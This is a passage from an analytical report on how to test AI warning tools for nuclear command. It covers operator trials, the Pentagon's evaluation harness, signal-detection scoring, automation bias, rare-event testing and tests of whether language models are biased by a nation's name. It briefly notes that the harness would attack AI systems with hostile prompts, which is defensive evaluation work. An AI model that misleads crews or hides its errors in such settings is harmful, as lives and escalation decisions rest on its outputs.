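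The third sprint compared plans from people with plans from software. Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best software produced plans that were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, against 48 percent for people. Comparing the best software with ordinary human performance favours the software. The figures also describe people and software working separately, so they don't measure how often an officer using the software would recognise the 3 percent of plans that are bad.

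### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing usually concerns engineering more than daily use. In the Air Force, it focuses at the basic level on flight safety, while operational testing focuses on tactics and operating concepts, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). If testers follow that division strictly, operators may not see a system until its design is nearly fixed.

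The Department of Defense guidebook argues for involving testers much earlier. It concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input. It also calls for developmental testers to examine "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the tool's reliability. If the imaginary warning tool works well over open ocean but badly where sunlight glints off cloud, a crew with calibrated trust would accept its labels over the ocean and check them carefully near the glint.

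At this stage operators receive a nearly complete tool, some training and a series of deliberately awkward inputs, such as a dead sensor or the same track reported twice. They can stop, ask an engineer what happened and try again. The result is a list of faults, each with the software version and the input that caused it, so that engineers can reproduce the problem. Operators' misunderstandings of the screen belong on the list too, even if the software followed its specification.

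In an operational test, operators should have only the training and instructions they would have in service, with no engineer beside them. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it is expected to perform. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether the instructions are good enough. Testers may also take physiological measurements of operators.

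For rare or dangerous conditions, the manual recommends combining live testing with simulation. In the warning example, a real crew could sit at real consoles while a computer simulates an attack. Testers should record what the tool displayed, what the raw data showed, and what each person did and when. Without the raw data, testers couldn't tell a crew that sensibly rejected a false alarm from one that was ignoring every alarm.

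Test agencies have a lot of discretion. The manual requires them to define adequate testing themselves, and although it lists "workload" among the things to measure, it defines this as how much work the system can handle. An agency could therefore say it had followed the manual whether it put tired crews through a long night shift or gave rested crews a quiet morning and reported that the system processed every track.

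### Exercises and daily service

An operational test of the warning tool might end when the crew makes its report. In an exercise, the report then goes to watch officers, Strategic Command staff and the people advising the President, each of whom knows only what the last person passed on. Observers record what each recipient believed and compare it with what happened in the simulation. They could find, for instance, that "probable missile" became "missile" between the second and third calls. The organisers also have to keep simulated data off live displays, or they risk repeating the 1979 training tape incident.

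Exercises are still a limited guide to war. Hayes revives a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, that connections in a nuclear war would come and go as aircraft moved out of range, batteries ran down and attacks disturbed the atmosphere, so no single percentage could describe how well the network would work. The same applies to a warning tool that depends on the network for data. An exercise could show how a crew copes when one of three data feeds stops, but nobody knows which feeds would stop in a real attack, or in what order.

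Once the tool is in service, its operators report faults. They need a way to flag a suspect output within a few seconds during a shift, and somebody has to tell them the outcome, or they will stop reporting. A useful report gives the software version, the input, the output and what the crew did. The manual also tells test organisations to support monitoring after fielding, help detect changes in the incoming data, and support a way of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

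Crews' reports of the tool's errors will overrepresent false alarms, because crews can report a false alarm once they know it was false but can't report a launch that neither they nor the tool noticed. Suppose the log after a year contains 200 false alarms and no missed launches. Engineers might raise the alert threshold to please the crew, although the log contains no evidence about how many launches the tool would then miss. Experienced operators can partly correct for this by re-examining a random sample of the tracks the tool dismissed.

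Strategic Command already has a precedent for regular testing. Under SI 526-01, initial tests estimate a weapon's reliability to a specified precision, and annual follow-on tests check for a specified amount of decline in it. A warning tool could follow a similar schedule, with new simulated launches and a different crew each year, in addition to any tests after a software update.

### The Pentagon's evaluation harness

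On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a system that would make some of this testing routine. Its Defense Innovation Unit released the notice, named MYSTIC DEPOT, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) quotes it at length. An evaluation harness is software that connects to an AI system, runs it through a set of tasks and scores the results in a standard way. The government wanted it to work with any vendor's product, on unclassified, secret and top secret work, and on networks with no outside connection. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

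Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, quotes a requirement in the request to assess whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes" than either could alone. The harness should therefore support trials with people only, AI only, and both together.

Trials of the crew alone, the tool alone, and the crew with the tool are all useful. Suppose the crew alone reports 88 of 100 simulated launches, the tool alone reports 95, and the crew with the tool reports 92. A buyer who compares only the two crew results would see an improvement of four launches and might be satisfied. The tool-only trial shows that the team still did worse than the software, perhaps because the crew dismissed correct alerts. This wouldn't justify removing the crew, who may also have stopped dozens of false alarms, but testers would need to find out why the crew dismissed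 any correct alerts.

The harness should also simulate "operational stress" and failing networks in a reproducible environment, and automatically attack the AI with hostile prompts. These are good tests of software, which can repeat one scenario a thousand times overnight. But a crew remembers what happened in the first run, so each human trial needs either new scenarios or new people, whom the harness can't supply. It can still present the scenarios and record the results.

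ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* says that vendors must also establish performance baselines using open models. These baselines would show whether a product is better than other software, but testers would need the people-only trial to learn whether the product helps a crew.

The notice shows that officials wanted to buy a harness, not that a working one exists. They intended to use it across many programmes, and the published extracts do not single out nuclear command. The extracts describe subject matter experts using the harness to assess workload, usability and mission performance, but do not specify whether ordinary operators would be at the controls.

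### Who should take part

A trial of the warning tool should start with ordinary warning crews, including new members and people at the end of a run of night shifts. The watch officers who supervise them should take part too, because they decide what to report up the chain of command and how to word it. Senior advisers should also take part, because they may get one sentence about the tool's output and have to tell a president how much to rely on it. Advisers need no training on the software, since testers can read them the sentence, ask how likely an attack is, and compare the answer with the evidence the crew had.

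Developers are poor substitutes for operators in testing because they know the tool too well. A developer who sees a score of 0.62 knows that it comes from a model with a poor record on short tracks and treats it with caution, whereas an officer may reasonably take it to mean a 62 percent chance of a missile. Developers also tend to avoid inputs that they know will break the software, often without noticing.

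Expert testers are more independent, but they have usually seen many faulty systems and expect a trial to contain planted errors, so they look for the one false track in twenty. A crew member who has seen the tool work correctly for eight months has little reason to look, and a test of automation bias has to measure what that person does. Testers who try every new version also become unusually skilled with it. They are valuable for finding faults, but their success rate is a poor estimate of the crew's.

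Sceptics should take part as well, such as officers who dealt with false alarms from an earlier system or who dislike the idea of the new one. They are most useful early on, when testers are listing unacceptable errors and choosing awkward inputs, because they will suggest failures that the tool's supporters would rather not think about. In the operational test, the proportion of sceptics should be roughly the same as in the force. A trial full of sceptics would underestimate how often crews accept wrong outputs, while a trial full of volunteers would probably overestimate it, since people who volunteer to try new software tend to like it.

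Under SI 526-01, the weapons that the services test should, over the long term, be a true random sample of those deployed. Testers could choose warning crews the same way, by drawing names from the duty roster. Commanders may resist, because crews are scarce and a random draw will sometimes take a good crew off shift.

### A shared framework, and who would run it

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes a single standard for judging AI in nuclear command and in the upkeep of warheads. Five bodies would write it: the Pentagon's office for nuclear, chemical and biological defence policy, its general policy office, Strategic Command, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. Strategic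 Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then put it into practice. DARPA and the CDAO would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. The Council endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons and approves trade-offs between them.

Under the framework, testers would measure how often a model hallucinates on data close to what it would process in service. They would also stage attacks on the software and observe how it and its operators behave. For automation bias, the memo calls for trials as close to real deployment as possible, for example with operators who are "tired, distracted, or under pressure". The memo is more specific than the Pentagon manual about the operators' condition, and it covers generative AI, which the manual excludes.

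The memo puts Strategic Command in charge, which makes sense because the command knows how people would use the tools and what an error could lead to. But Strategic Command is also the customer, and its former commander, General Cotton, publicly asked for software that would produce options in a couple of minutes. It may be reluctant to fail a tool it asked for. The CDAO is a partial check, although its job includes promoting AI as well as testing it. The memo gives no role to the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, or to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual and exists to test weapons independently of the people buying them.

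Common standards are scarce outside nuclear command too. In another memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists says that the Defense Department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. It proposes a central benchmarking hub led by the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit.

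Adding the operational test office to the nuclear framework would reduce the conflict of interest, but the Pentagon recently cut the office in half, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. She was discussing general contracts for commercial AI models, not nuclear systems, in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An office that small could approve a test plan for a warning tool, but it might struggle to send staff to observe operators on night shifts.

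## Measuring the operator and the system together

In the basic test design, the crew alone, the tool alone and the crew using the tool all judge the same events. Testers need to know the correct answer for every event, either because they simulated it or because later evidence settled what it was.

Testers can rerun the tool on the same event, but a crew would remember it. With 200 events and 20 crews, testers could have ten crews judge the first hundred events unaided and the second hundred with the tool, while the other ten crews do the reverse. Crews then judge every event both with and without the tool, and no crew sees the same event twice. Within each group, half the crews should start with the tool, in case people improve or tire during the day. Testers also shuffle the events for each crew, because a run of attacks would lead people to expect another.

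A crew using the tool can score higher than an unaided crew but lower than the tool alone, and the total scores don't show why. Comparing the crew's score with the tool's shows which is more accurate, but not whether they fail on the same events. If both miss launches under thick cloud, they will still miss them when working together, so testers should also compare their errors event by event.

Averages can hide large differences between people. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared people working alone, software alone, and teams of people and software on a task from civilian medicine, marking brief disturbances in sleep recordings. The software and the average team both beat the average person working alone, mainly by finding more of the disturbances. The teams averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of disturbances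 found with the share of marks that were correct, but one team scored only about 0.43, close to the level of people working alone.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A crew's hit rate depends both on how well it can tell threats from harmless events and on how much evidence it wants before it reports one. Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of radar research, separates the two. It uses a function, z, that turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

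sensitivity: *d′* = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: *c* = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

These come from a model in which each event gives the crew some amount of evidence for an attack. The amounts from harmless events form a bell curve centred on 0, those from threats form a curve of the same width centred on *d′*, and the crew reports anything above a cut-off, *k*. The share of harmless events above the cut-off is F, so z(F) = −*k*. The share of threats above it is H, so z(H) = *d′* − *k*. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves *d′*, the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, *c*, is *k* − *d′*/2, which is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the curves. The crew is reluctant to report a threat when *c* is positive and reports readily when *c* is negative.

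Here is an invented trial with 100 threats and 100 harmless events.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.645 | −1.645 | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| Crew alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.842 | −1.282 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Crew with tool | 0.93 | 0.09 | 1.476 | −1.341 | 2.82 | −0.07 |

With the tool, the crew separates threats from harmless events much better and is no longer reluctant to report. The crew gets 184 of the 200 events right with the tool and 170 without it, while the tool alone gets 190 right.

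A crew that reports every threat has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of threats. With this correction, a perfect score produces a lower z on a shorter test. A crew that reports all of 10 threats has a corrected hit rate of 10.5/11 and a z of about 1.69, while a crew that reports all of 100 has a corrected hit rate of 100.5/101 and a z of about 2.58.

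### How a good team score can hide weak checking

In this trial the tool made 10 errors and gave 190 correct outputs. The crew caught only 2 of the errors and wrongly overrode 8 of the correct outputs, so the team finished with 8 + 8 = 16 errors. Neither H nor F shows this total. In the table below, Crew A is the crew from the example, and Crew B is another crew with exactly the same score.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
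|---|---|---|
| Caught a threat the tool missed (of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Caught a false alarm by the tool (of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Dismissed a correct alert (of 95) | 3 | 6 |
| Overrode a correct "harmless" label (of 95) | 5 | 8 |
| Threats the team missed | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms the team raised | 9 | 9 |

Both teams have a *d′* of 2.82, but Crew B catches four times as many of the tool's errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which designs tests of how well people work with AI for employers, proposes measuring this difference by treating checking as a separate detection task. A hit is an error that the person corrects, and a false alarm is a correct statement that the person changes. By this measure, with the correction for small counts, Crew A's *d′* for checking is about 0.95 and Crew B's is about 2.18. Crew A's checking is better than chance,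 since it overrode 20 percent of the wrong outputs and only 4 percent of the right ones, but it would have scored higher by agreeing with everything.

The difference matters if the tool gets worse. Suppose new conditions raise its errors from 10 in 200 to 40 in 200, and each crew keeps catching errors and overriding correct outputs at the same rates. Crew A's team would make about 39 errors, more than the 30 the crew made without the tool. Crew B's team would make about 20. Real crews might become more careful once they noticed the tool failing, but a tester can't assume they would notice.

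Peh and colleagues also explain why an accurate tool makes its users hard to assess. A person who can't do the task can copy the AI's answer, and will then succeed as often as the AI does. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the "AI floor". If *c*ᵢ is the floor on a test question and *S* is the chance that the person has the skill to answer it, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = *S* + (1 − *S*) × *c*ᵢ

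With a floor of one half, a question of suitable difficulty gives only a third as much information about the person as one that the AI always fails, so an examiner needs three such questions to learn the same amount. A classifier that always gives the same answer is an extreme case. Its floor is 1 on 190 of the 200 events, because anybody who agrees with it will be right, so all the evidence about whether a crew can catch its errors comes from the other 10. Testers can add more events on which the tool fails, but they should then report the team's overall score separately, because the tool would be failing more often than it normally does.

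### Reliance and confidence

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. By a simple count, Crew A over-relied on the tool in 8 of the 10 cases where it was wrong and under-relied on it in 8 of the 190 where it was right. This count does not distinguish an operator who recognised a false track but accepted the tool's output anyway from one who could never have recognised it.

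To separate these cases, testers can ask operators for a judgement before they see the tool's output and again afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of distinction to describe advice-taking as signal detection. A hit occurs when the person is wrong at first, the AI is right and the person takes its advice. A false alarm occurs when the person is right at first and takes wrong advice. If *p* is the person's accuracy alone, *a* the AI's accuracy, and *h* and *f* the hit and false-alarm rates for taking advice, the team's accuracy is

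*p* × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *h*

The terms cover events where the person and the AI are both right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and where the person rightly takes it. The formula treats their errors as independent, which is optimistic because a faint track is hard for both.

*Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. By the same formula for independent errors, two operators who are each right 85 percent of the time and a tool that is right 95 percent of the time would together be right about 96.5 percent of the time. The team in the example was right 92 percent of the time. Some of that gap may come from errors that people and software share, but it suggests how much accuracy a crew can lose by seeing the tool's answer first. Asking operators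 for a first judgement takes time and may make them defend their own view, so testers should run some sessions without it.

The acceptance rate can be measured in service, when nobody knows the right answers, but it doesn't show whether operators accepted the right outputs. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. Its hypothetical example is software that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the recommendations are too hard to understand in time, one controller may start to ignore them and another may follow them anyway. Monitoring would probably detect both extremes, but it would miss Crew A, which overrode 10 of 200 outputs. Crew A's 95 percent acceptance rate matched the tool's 95 percent accuracy, but 8 of its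 10 overrides were mistakes.

But a crew should respond differently when the tool raises an alert. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the best policy for a person with an automatic detector, which is to require less evidence after an alert and more without one. Reporting a weak track because the tool flagged it is therefore not automation bias in itself. Testers can calculate *c* separately for events with and without an alert, then check whether the difference is larger than the tool's accuracy justifies.

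Testers need to measure confidence as well as accuracy. If operators state a probability with each report, testers can check the crew's calibration as well as the tool's. A crew is overconfident if only 70 percent of its "90 percent" reports are right. A tool's scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping the crew find its errors, as when a tool that is right 95 percent of the time displays "95 percent" beside every track. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term metacognitive sensitivity for the ability to show more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. In its mathematical model, people sometimes make better decisions with a less accurate AI that has this ability than with a more accurate one that lacks it.

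### Time, workload and awareness

Time to decide runs from when an event appears on the screen to when the crew reports or dismisses it. The average is a poor summary when a missile may leave only minutes to decide, because a few very slow reports could matter more than many quick ones. Testers should give the share of events that crews judged correctly within the time limit, and the times of the slowest reports. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because someone who forwards the AI's answer unread will always be fastest. If a tool halves the average time in a warning test, it may have made the crew's work easier, or the crew may have stopped checking its answers. Times for the events the tool got wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

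Workload is the effort a task demands relative to what the person can give. Testers usually measure it with questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects of a task. Testers can also give operators a small extra job, such as pressing a button when a tone sounds, and treat slower responses as a sign that the main task is taking more of their attention. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring workload in both normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits, and checking that people can still understand the tool's information when workload suddenly rises. The guidebook also warns that people often lose engagement as AI takes over their tasks, so low workload can be a bad sign too.

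Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People's ratings of their own awareness can be wrong because somebody who has missed a track doesn't know about it. The guidebook calls for measures beyond self-report, but advises testers not to commit to them without enough resources. One method is to pause the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the crew how many tracks are active, which sensors have seen each one and where each is heading. These pauses can disturb the rest of the session, so testers may prefer to keep them out of timed runs.

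Questions of this kind can reveal that a correct report was made for bad reasons. Suppose a crew correctly reports a launch and, with the screens blank, explains that satellite and radar both confirmed it. If the radar had detected nothing, the crew was right by luck. Peh and colleagues use a similar check, switching off the AI and questioning people about the work they have just submitted. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. The guidebook likewise says that, for military AI, good test results are not enough evidence by themselves and testers must find out whether people and software decided for valid reasons. It also says that measures of human-machine teamwork are still incomplete, so testers have better tools for assessing the crew and the software separately than for assessing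 how they work together.

### Why a test full of attacks misleads

Half the events in the invented trial were threats, but a real crew may never see an attack in an entire career. When people expect to find nothing, they search differently and miss more of the targets that do appear, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched pictures for a target. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

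It also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, but as the researchers point out, one would expect people to try harder with patients they believe are real.

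*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, so *c* rose, while *d′* showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

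The mammography rates give a rough idea of how such a shift could affect the invented warning team. The radiologists' *c* was about −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in routine work, a rise of 0.44. Nobody knows whether warning crews shift by this much, but if the team's *c* rose by the same amount and its *d′* stayed at 2.82, its hit rate would fall from 93 to 85 percent and its false-alarm rate from 9 to about 4 percent. With the same tool and the same skill, the team would miss 15 threats in 100 instead of 7.

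They may shift more, because attacks are much rarer than the targets in most experiments. Caruso and colleagues found few studies in which targets appeared in under 1 percent of trials. One exception used data from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

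The remedy depends on the cause of the misses. If crews are too reluctant to report, changing the instructions or thresholds might help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. If that is the cause, shorter watches would be a more natural remedy. A warning watch also differs from mammography and baggage screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes searching an image that stays on the screen from watching for a signal that comes and goes. Warning is closer to the second task because a rocket's heat is visible only briefly. An alert from the tool can also direct a crew's attention in a way that a plain image does not.

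### Hiding rare events in routine work

A more realistic test hides a few simulated attacks in long stretches of ordinary events, but this takes a lot of crew time. If 1 percent of events are attacks, a test with 50 attacks needs 5,000 events. At one event a minute, that is about 83 hours for each condition, and at one attack per thousand events it is more than 830 hours. If *d′* stays fairly stable, testers can save time by measuring it in a short trial with many attacks and using the long sessions mainly to find out how far *c* moves. They would still need enough attacks in the long sessions to check that *d′* has not fallen.

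Evans and colleagues had to invent patient names, identity numbers and histories for their hidden mammograms, and stop the results from entering real medical records. No radiologist reported recognising a test case in routine work. The researchers couldn't choose which radiologist saw which case, and each radiologist saw only about eight, so they had to treat the whole practice as a single observer. A warning service that used this method would learn how its crews perform as a group but very little about any one of them.

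Airports in many countries routinely run similar tests. Their X-ray software projects a false gun or bomb into an image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests alter the behaviour they measure. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 trials with frequent targets and feedback, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. They also spent longer on pictures without a target, about 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it applied mainly to targets resembling those in the added trials.

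A few hidden tests could therefore make a warning crew look more alert than it is on a watch without tests. If the service ran the tests permanently, the extra alertness would be real, but it might not extend to missiles unlike those in the tests. It could also bring more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, and those bursts also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such rise, but their task was simple and false alarms were already very rare.

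The test must also give crews the same feedback they get in service. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in *c* was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right. A warning crew that dismisses a track may never learn whether it was right, so a test that reveals each answer could make the crew seem more reluctant than it would be on duty.

Putting a false attack on a live warning display is far riskier than putting a false gun in a suitcase, as the 1979 training tape incident showed. Someone would have to intercept the crew's report, and that person could not take part in the test because they would know about it. A simulator avoids this danger, but the crew knows that no real missile is coming and may expect the exercise to include an attack. Testers can weaken that expectation by running most sessions without an attack and telling crews this in advance.

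## Building scenarios that expose bias

A test that hides a few simulated attacks among thousands of ordinary events shows roughly how often a crew makes mistakes on a normal watch. It is a slow way to find out why, because most ordinary events are easy and any one error could have several causes. In a scenario-based stress test, testers design situations that are likely to cause failure, so that they can tell what caused it. The failure rate in a stress test, like that in a test full of attacks, is a poor guide to how often crews fail on ordinary duty.

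Testers start with the important decisions that the tool affects. A tool that labels heat tracks for a warning crew, for example, affects whether the crew reports a track, how certain the crew claims to be, and whether a watch officer convenes a conference. For each decision, testers list the factors that could mislead the people making it, such as the country named on the screen, a missing sensor, a very confident label or a shortage of time. They then vary these factors between scenarios. Five factors with two settings each produce 32 versions of a single event, so testers have to choose the combinations that worry them most.

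Testers then write down the correct answer before anyone sees the tool's output, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons to defend it. The correct answer is the one the evidence supports at that moment, which may differ from what is happening in the script. If only the satellite has detected a plume so far, the right report may be "possible launch, unconfirmed", even in a scenario where the missile is real. A crew that reports a confirmed attack at that point has made a mistake, even though the attack is later confirmed. Some questions, such as which response option to list first, have no correct answer, but testers can still check whether the tool's answer changes when an irrelevant detail does.

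Scenarios also need careful writing. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, proliferation and arms control. A security studies specialist wrote each scenario, and a second specialist and a third reviewer checked it. Other reviewers looked for wording that could push a model towards one option, and military officers judged a sample for realism. The study didn't involve operators or a nuclear system, but a team writing scenarios for warning crews could use the same process.

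Operators then run the scenarios. After a failure, testers review the session record to find where something first departed from the correct answer. They should check this suspected cause on new scenarios, because the operators and developers have already seen the old ones. A tool adjusted until it passes known scenarios may still fail on others.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two scenarios that are identical except for one detail, usually the name of a state. If the tool or the crew responds to them differently, the cause is either that detail or chance.

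*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models from 2024 on 400 scenarios in which one country could be swapped for another. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Both studies varied the state receiving the advice, but a warning crew's tool has to assess the state that might be attacking. A model could be biased at one of these tasks and not the other.

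Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, came closer to the second task. They described possible violations of international law, such as an attack by one country's forces on another, and swapped attacker and target. Seven models analysed both versions, and a separate model scored, from 0 to 15, how unevenly each had treated the two countries. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also ran the scenarios with invented countries and with real countries that have no recent quarrel. Every model treated pairs of hostile countries 0.5 to 2.1 points more unevenly than these controls.

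Two more of the study's precautions would suit a trial with crews. The researchers had some answers scored again with the country names masked, in case the scorer was biased. Whoever grades a warning crew's reports should likewise not know which state the scenario named. The researchers also counted cases in which a model refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. One model rejected the scenario for a single country in 22 percent of the hostile pairs. An analyst who gets an answer about State B but an objection about State A is receiving biased help, even if both responses are accurate.

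For example, testers could give a warning tool 40 invented pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair show the same track, but one attributes it to State A and the other to State B. The tool classifies each case as threatening or not.

| | State B's track threatening | State B's track not threatening |
|---|---|---|
| State A's track threatening | 10 | 14 |
| State A's track not threatening | 4 | 12 |

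In 22 pairs the tool gives both versions the same label. These pairs don't show which state it treats as more threatening, so McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, sets them aside. It uses the other 18, in which the tool called only State A's track threatening 14 times and only State B's 4 times. If the name made no difference, each of these disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 18 tosses is

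(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads. The exact test doubles the probability because a 14 to 4 split in favour of State B would have been just as surprising, giving a *p* of about 0.03.

This is fairly good evidence that the name affects this version of the tool on scenarios like these. The evidence would be weaker if testers had made the 40 pairs by lightly editing eight originals, because one odd original could then produce five disagreements. Abboud and colleagues allow for this by treating all pairs from the same original as a group when they calculate their margins of error.

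The evidence would also be weaker if testers had compared many states and reported only the most striking result. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 possible pairs. If testers got 18 disagreements for each pair, they should expect about one split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4, even if names had no effect.

Random inconsistency can hide a real bias, though it is unlikely to make an unbiased tool look biased. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and on escalation questions all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. A tool this inconsistent will give the two halves of some pairs different labels even when the name has no influence. These random disagreements should fall about equally on both sides, which makes a real imbalance harder to detect. Ten extra disagreements, five each way, would turn 14 to 4 into 19 to 9 and raise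 *p* to about 0.09. Testers can reduce this noise by running each version several times and using the most common answer.

### When the states really differ

A tool may be right to treat two states differently. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests that "bias" should mean skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". McNemar's test can detect different behaviour, but it can't establish whether the difference is justified. If State A often tests missiles without notice, while State B announces its tests and mostly launches satellites, an unannounced plume is more likely to be a missile over State A than over State B. A tool that ignored this would discard relevant information. Jensen and colleagues concede that the advice in their own benchmark may vary with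 the state for good strategic reasons, and that swapping names can't settle whether it does.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) proposes measuring bias as the gap between how a model portrays a state and how that state behaves. In one test, a model votes on draft United Nations resolutions as the representative of a permanent member of the Security Council, and the researchers compare its votes with the real ones. By this measure, a model that has Russia vote against a resolution is biased only if Russia did not vote against it. Across five tests, the four models tended to portray China and Russia as more obstructive than they were in the reference record, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive.

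One of the five tests shows how hard it is to choose the reference. The researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the model that a veto had defeated them, and asked which member had probably cast it. Because nobody had vetoed these resolutions, the researchers treated any concentration of guesses on one country as bias, and the guesses concentrated on Russia. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, so a well-informed person would often have guessed it too. Some of what the researchers counted as bias may therefore be accurate knowledge under their own definition.

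For a warning tool, the reference could come from launch records. In the table above, the tool called State A's tracks threatening in 24 of 40 cases and State B's in 14, a gap of 25 percentage points. Suppose analysts had worked out beforehand that the two states' records justify a gap of 10 points. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the tool's gap runs from roughly 6 to 44 points, which includes 10. The result would still show fairly clearly that the state's name affects the tool's calls, but it would not be good evidence that the effect is larger than the records justify.

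Testers can avoid some of this argument by checking only the tool's estimate of whether a track is climbing like a missile. That estimate should depend only on the track's path, whereas a judgment about whether the launch is hostile also depends on who launched it. If the estimate changes when only the state's name changes, testers can call that an error without studying any state's launch record.

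Invented countries also help, because the tool has no history of them to draw on. But swapping the countries in a scenario can change how believable it is. An experienced crew may find a surprise attack by one ally on another absurd, and if they dismiss the track for that reason, testers learn only that the crew found the script implausible. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their model tests.

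### Past false alarms as templates

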